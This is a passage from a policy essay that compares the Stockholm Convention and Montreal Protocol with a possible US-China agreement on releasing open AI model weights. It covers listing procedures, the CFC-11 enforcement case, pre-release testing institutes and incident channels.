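Both bodies try to reach consensus. If they fail, the committee can decide by a two-thirds majority and the conference by three-quarters, so no single country can block a listing. But any member can opt out of a listing within a year of the UN's formal notice. A country can also declare when it joins that new listings will bind it only if it ratifies them, as China and India did. In 2020 India's cabinet approved the ratification of seven listings, some of them 11 years old.

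The United States signed the Convention in 2001 but never ratified it. Ratifying it would have required changing TSCA and the American pesticide law, and Congress could not agree on how the country should respond when other members added chemicals. American officials attend the conferences as observers and cannot vote. A treaty on model weights could easily go unratified too, since it would also need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate and probably a new law.

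Listing deals mostly with chemicals that companies already sell. Article 3 also covers new ones. A member that has a system for assessing new pesticides or industrial chemicals must regulate them with the aim of preventing the production and use of any that have the characteristics of a POP. Nobody has to propose the chemical or wait for a vote. The duty doesn't require other countries to create such a system, and its successes are hard to count because the chemicals never reach the market. Even so, it is the part of the treaty most worth copying for weights, because national regulators apply internationally agreed criteria before release.

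The Convention's results are mixed, and no single figure sums them up. Henk van den Berg and colleagues estimated that global use of DDT fell by about 30 percent between 2001 and 2014, to roughly 3,800 tonnes a year, most of it in India. Levels of several older POPs in air and human milk have also fallen, although many countries had banned those chemicals before the treaty. Destroying old stocks has gone badly, as the missed PCB deadline showed.

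### How the Montreal Protocol became stricter

The first version of the Montreal Protocol would not have stopped chlorine from building up in the stratosphere. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989 and to halve it by 1998. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. Developing countries generally had about ten years longer and had to finish by 2010. The treaty now has separate articles for ten groups of chemicals, as UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* shows.

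Governments could move this quickly because tightening the schedule for a chemical the treaty already covers requires only an "adjustment", which binds every member automatically. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which each country must ratify. If consensus fails, members can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. The UN's *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone* records that the adjustments of November 1992 bound all members from 22 September 1993, ten months later. Another set, in *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995), took effect eight months after members adopted it.

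Members of the Montreal Protocol must also refuse to trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, unless those countries show that they comply anyway. The ban extends to some products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators. This gave exporting countries a reason to join. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, joined in 1992, probably in part because of the trade rules. The Stockholm Convention's trade rules are much milder. They allow members to export some listed chemicals to non-members if the importing government certifies each year how it will use them and commits to limiting releases.

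Poorer countries also got money from the Multilateral Fund, which governments set up in 1990 to pay the extra costs of switching to alternatives, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory. Donors and recipients have equal numbers of seats on its executive committee. The fund has approved about $4 billion over more than three decades.

Members of the Montreal Protocol have phased out about 98 percent of the production and use of ozone-destroying chemicals, compared with 1990. Scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2065 over Antarctica. The treaty worked because governments stopped adding CFCs to the air early enough, and the atmosphere is slowly removing those already there. By contrast, a similar treaty on model weights would leave earlier releases in place even if every country complied fully.

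### The illegal CFC-11 emissions

Manufacturers used the gas CFC-11 to make insulating foam. Old foam and refrigerators still leak it, but production for most uses should have ended everywhere by 2010, so scientists expected the amount in the air to fall steadily faster.

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues, many of them at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, reported that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. The best explanation was a rise in global emissions of about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent. Differences between the northern and southern hemispheres suggested a source in the north, probably in eastern Asia. Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted making foam with CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

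In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues estimated where the gas was coming from by combining weather models with measurements from the islands of Jeju in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Concentrations at these stations rise when the wind blows from a polluting region. They found that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This explained at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. No station was well placed to trace the rest.

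Chinese authorities inspected foam makers and closed illegal plants. Two studies in 2021 reported that global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and that emissions from eastern China had fallen to their earlier level or below it. The researchers thought governments had probably avoided a long delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

The CFC-11 case was a success for the Montreal Protocol, because scientists detected a violation that no government had reported and the emissions then stopped. However, the first public report came about six years after emissions began to rise. That delay was tolerable because each year's illegal emissions were small compared with the CFC-11 already in the air, but even six days can be too long when model weights are released.

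### What could monitor models

Air stations work without the polluter's permission, a small number can cover a large area, and they can measure pollution as well as detect it.

Monitoring published weights is in some ways easier than monitoring pollutants. Anyone can download a public model and test it, and a developer who wants people to use a model cannot hide it. CAISI took about three weeks to assess GLM-5.2 after its release, far less time than it took to trace CFC-11. Anonymous uploads are harder to trace, but investigators may be able to identify the original model by comparing weights. Members of a treaty could therefore easily establish that somebody had published a forbidden model, but they would struggle to do anything useful about it.

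Monitors would have to detect a dangerous model before its release, while the developer still has the only copy. Large data centres use a lot of electricity and satellites can photograph them, so governments have some idea who could train a leading model. But a monitor that watched only for huge new training runs would have missed GLM-5.3, whose gains over GLM-5.2 came from later training.

The closest equivalent to the stations on Jeju and Hateruma would be a network of testing institutes that examine models before publication. The British and American institutes' work on Kimi K3 shows that outsiders can test a Chinese model a few days before its weights are released. Nine countries and the EU founded a network of such institutes in 2024, without China. The network would be far more useful if it included a Chinese institute with access to unreleased models, and if members agreed on common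 tests in advance. Unlike an air-monitoring station, an institute needs the developer or its government to give it access. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies might reveal a concealed model, but a treaty should not rely on them.

Confidentiality is another difficulty. The Stockholm Convention does not let members treat information about health and safety as confidential. But institutes that test models would have to share their detailed methods only with each other and publish only their conclusions, for the same reason a national regulator would.

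### A procedure four years long

In 2021, the European Union proposed listing chlorpyrifos, an insecticide that damages the nervous system, under the Stockholm Convention. An Indian pesticide manufacturers' association led the opposition with the Indian government's support, according to AgriBusiness Global's *India*. In May 2025, members agreed to list it. The listing took effect on 9 October 2026, according to COLEAD's *Chlorpyrifos addition to the Stockholm Convention*.

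The chlorpyrifos listing has 22 exemptions, though the review committee had recommended only seven. Pesticide Action and Agroecology Network's *PAN International at Stockholm* (2025) objects that the committee's experts never reviewed the expanded list. Eighteen of the exemptions cover particular crops and pests. Down To Earth's *Countries list hazardous chlorpyrifos for elimination with 22 exemptions under Stockholm Convention* reports that Russia and Costa Rica made late requests for rapeseed and pineapples. Exemptions usually expire five years after a listing takes effect, so even without an extension, some farmers can legally use chlorpyrifos until October 2031, a decade after the EU's proposal.

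Even so, this case was not unusually slow. PFOA also took four years, and short-chain chlorinated paraffins, used in metalworking and plastics, took 11.

Open models trail the best closed ones by about four to seven months in cyber ability. The procedure for listing chlorpyrifos took four years, roughly seven to twelve times that lag. At that pace, if a government had proposed GLM-5.3 for listing when its weights came out in August 2026, members would decide in August 2030, when the available open models would probably be many generations ahead of it. Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol are faster, but they still took eight to ten months to come into force, or about one to two and a half times the lag, not counting the negotiations.

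A committee that listed models one at a time could not plausibly keep up with new releases. Governments would have to agree on the dangerous abilities and the tests in advance, then let national regulators apply them to each new model, as Article 3 of the Stockholm Convention does for new chemicals. They would also need a quick way to revise the tests. The Convention is a bad example here because changing the screening criteria in Annex D requires consensus, so one country could keep an obsolete threshold in place for years. It would be better for a technical panel to update the tests, with changes taking effect after perhaps 30 days unless a third of the members objected.

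### Why Montreal succeeded

Four conditions helped the Montreal Protocol, and frontier weights meet them only partly.

| Condition | CFCs | Frontier weights |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Strong: a small number of chemical companies | Partial: few companies train the models, but many people can modify them |
| Available substitutes | Strong for most uses by the early 1990s | Partial: hosted access and older models, but not for everyone |
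| Shared harm | Strong: every country needs the ozone layer | Strong for pandemics, weak for cyberattacks |
| Trade leverage | Strong: members could stop chemicals and products at the border | Weak for files, possibly stronger for chips |

DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, so governments could reach much of the industry by persuading a few companies. Similarly, few companies can train an open model close to the frontier, and many of them are in China. But unlike CFC customers, who could not make more of the chemical from what they bought, people who download a model can copy and modify it. An agreement that covers the original developers could therefore miss the people most likely to produce a harmful derivative.

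DuPont found it easier to support controls because it expected to sell substitutes. But a treaty need not wait until substitutes exist, because the prospect of regulation can encourage companies to develop them. DuPont cut back its research into substitutes in the early 1980s, when it no longer expected regulation, and expanded it again when controls looked likely. A rule on dangerous weights might likewise lead developers to invest in filtered training data and secure ways to study a model. Secure access would help researchers more than companies that need their own copy, and open developers might earn nothing from it.

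Ozone loss was unusually well suited to an agreement. In 1987 the EPA estimated that meeting the treaty's first schedule would cost the United States about $21 billion, while the health benefits would be worth about $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted. The United States therefore had good reason to cut CFCs alone. Most countries don't have the same reason to withhold a model, because a rival's release may cancel the benefit.

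A pandemic would endanger every country, including the one that published the model. The harm from cyberattacks is less evenly shared, because a country with good defences may suffer less than its rivals, and governments conduct such attacks themselves. This is a reason for countries to agree rules on biological weapons first, even though the recent evidence about open models is mostly about hacking.

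Any trade leverage would have to come from chips, because border controls cannot stop weight files. After the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that Chinese companies had ordered few because China was trying to build its own chips. If he is right, the leverage may already be weakening.

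American chip controls also lack a feature that made the Montreal Protocol's trade rules effective. A country could escape those rules by joining the treaty or complying with it. China cannot get more chips by stopping the release of dangerous weights, so the controls give it no reason to stop.

### The plastics talks

The negotiations over a plastics treaty show what can happen when these conditions are missing. Governments began negotiating in 2022 and hoped to finish by the end of 2024, but they failed to agree then and again in August 2025. The chair resigned that October. In February 2026 delegates elected Julio Cordano of Chile as the new chair after two rounds of secret voting, according to IISD, an institute that follows environmental negotiations. Heads of delegation scheduled private talks for September 2026, and Trash Hero's *One Year Since the Plastics Treaty Talks Collapsed.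 Has Anything Changed?* gives 13 to 24 March 2027 as the dates of the next formal session.

The main dispute is whether the plastics treaty should limit production or deal only with waste. Trash Hero, a campaign group that wants limits on production, blames the plastics industry for the deadlock. Several oil-producing countries also depend on the industry for income. The world makes more than 400 million tonnes of plastic a year, compared with about a million tonnes of CFCs at their peak, and no small set of substitutes could replace plastic in every use. Negotiators have also never settled whether they can vote on the treaty's contents if consensus fails, which gives each objector considerable power.

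Like plastics, open models have a huge range of uses, and their supporters include whole industries and some governments. A proposal to limit open weights in general would probably meet the same kind of resistance as limits on plastics, and much of it would be justified. A proposal limited to models that substantially help people make biological weapons would affect far fewer products. It would be closer to phasing out CFCs, if evaluators could agree on which models qualified.

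### Where China and the United States stand

China's government supports open models but also insists on security, and the two aims can conflict. Webster points out that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. It allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which suggests that officials did not consider the risk of those releases unacceptable.

They also had reasons to welcome open models, which bring Chinese technology into companies around the world, attract investors and staff to start-ups, and put pressure on the high prices of American developers. American chip controls add another reason, because a company with few chips struggles to serve customers while training its next model, and users of open weights supply their own computers.

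Webster doubts that fear of political dissent would lead to a ban, because the government already monitors domestic internet services closely and few people could afford to run the best models privately. He thinks a growing cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more plausible cause. The government seems to be at least considering limits. Reuters reported in July that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to AsiaOne, and the draft export catalogue followed in October.

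Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September, at the time of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The two governments then announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for telling each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both sides, but the White House wrote "super intelligence" where China wrote "AI". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

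Public statements do not yet explain who will staff the incident channel or what happens after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If one government uses the channel to report a dangerous model after publication, the other can warn its defenders but cannot stop the model from spreading. The channel could achieve more if governments also reported thefts of weights and worrying test results from models due for release.

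On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This is the most relevant part of the talks for open weights, although exchanging practices involves much less commitment than accepting common limits. Nine days later in Shenzhen, President Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

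Bessent said after the meeting that Trump and Xi had nevertheless agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. He also said that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models and that American companies needed to keep their lead. The military pledge suggests that the two governments can accept a narrow limit while competing elsewhere. But the pledge has little effect on their companies, whereas a limit on weights would stop some of them from releasing products. Trump and Xi may discuss AI again in mid-December, when both expect to attend the G20 summit in Miami.

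The commitments Bessent described do not include a shared threshold for releasing weights. In May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed in Seoul to work on common thresholds for severe AI risks, including the risk of AI helping people with biological weapons, in time for a summit in Paris the following February. China did not sign, and the Paris summit adopted no thresholds. Sixteen companies, including Z.ai (then called Zhipu), promised in Seoul to set their own thresholds, which left each company free to decide how much risk was too much.

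### The smallest agreement that could work

The smallest useful agreement would cover the United States and China, since their companies train most of the leading models, and would leave ordinary open models alone. It could take the form of matching national rules, which would avoid the long wait for a treaty. Each government would make five commitments:

1. Require developers to notify a national institute before publishing the weights of a highly capable model.
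2. Hold the weights for up to 30 days while the institute runs agreed tests for help with biological weapons.
3. Stop publication if the modified model exceeds a common danger level and adds substantially to what people can already do.
4. Tell the other government the result, and use the incident channel to report a leak or a theft.
5. Review each refusal every six months, and end it if an equally dangerous model has become public.

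The agreement would not cover hosted models, so a developer could still sell access to a model whose weights it could not publish. It would also leave out most hacking abilities at first, because the two governments are less likely to trust each other on those. This is a large omission, given how capable GLM-5.3 is at cyberattacks, but if both countries used the same test for biological weapons risks, they would have a working procedure that they could extend to hacking.

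An agreement to withhold weights would burden China more than the United States. The leading American companies already keep their best models closed, while Chinese companies publish theirs partly because they lack the chips to serve everybody. If the United States asked them to withhold weights and also denied them chips, it would block both of their ways of reaching customers. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators dealt with unequal burdens by offering money and extra time. The United States could license more chips for hosting withheld models, with inspections to check their use. American officials would reasonably worry that the same chips could train better models or serve the Chinese military, so this might be the hardest term to settle.

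Poorer countries would lose too if the best models stayed on foreign servers. A modest equivalent of the Multilateral Fund could pay for hosted access, help local developers adapt safe open models, and support defences such as disease monitoring. The fund would not fully compensate a country that did not want to depend on American or Chinese companies.

Companies in countries outside an agreement could undermine it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five countries each have a developer able to publish a model above the danger level within a year, and each country has an independent 30 percent chance of allowing this. The chance that all five prevent publication is 0.7⁵, or 17 percent. If two of them make an agreement that cuts their chances of allowing publication to 10 percent each, the chance that all five prevent it rises only to 28 percent. If all five join, it rises to 59 percent.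 But if only two countries have such developers, an agreement between them raises the chance that both prevent publication from 49 to 81 percent.

Two members may therefore be enough at the start, but the agreement would have to add countries before their developers reached the danger level. The number of countries that matter will keep growing as training gets cheaper. France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates already have companies that publish capable models, and these countries might join more willingly if they helped write the tests.

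Either founding government could also cheat by approving a favored domestic company's model after a weak test. This would be harder if the other country's institute repeated part of the test, but neither government will readily let its rival examine an unreleased model. They could start with testers from a third country that both accept, working on the developer's premises. If a government still allowed a forbidden release, the other could restrict the developer's access to chips, cloud services and customers. Because the release can't be undone, these restrictions could only deter later violations.

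A thief or a disgruntled employee could break the agreement without any government's consent, and so could a small team that found a cheap way to make an existing open model dangerous. No notification rule would reliably stop them. The agreement should therefore require members to secure unreleased weights against theft and to prepare in case a dangerous model becomes public anyway.
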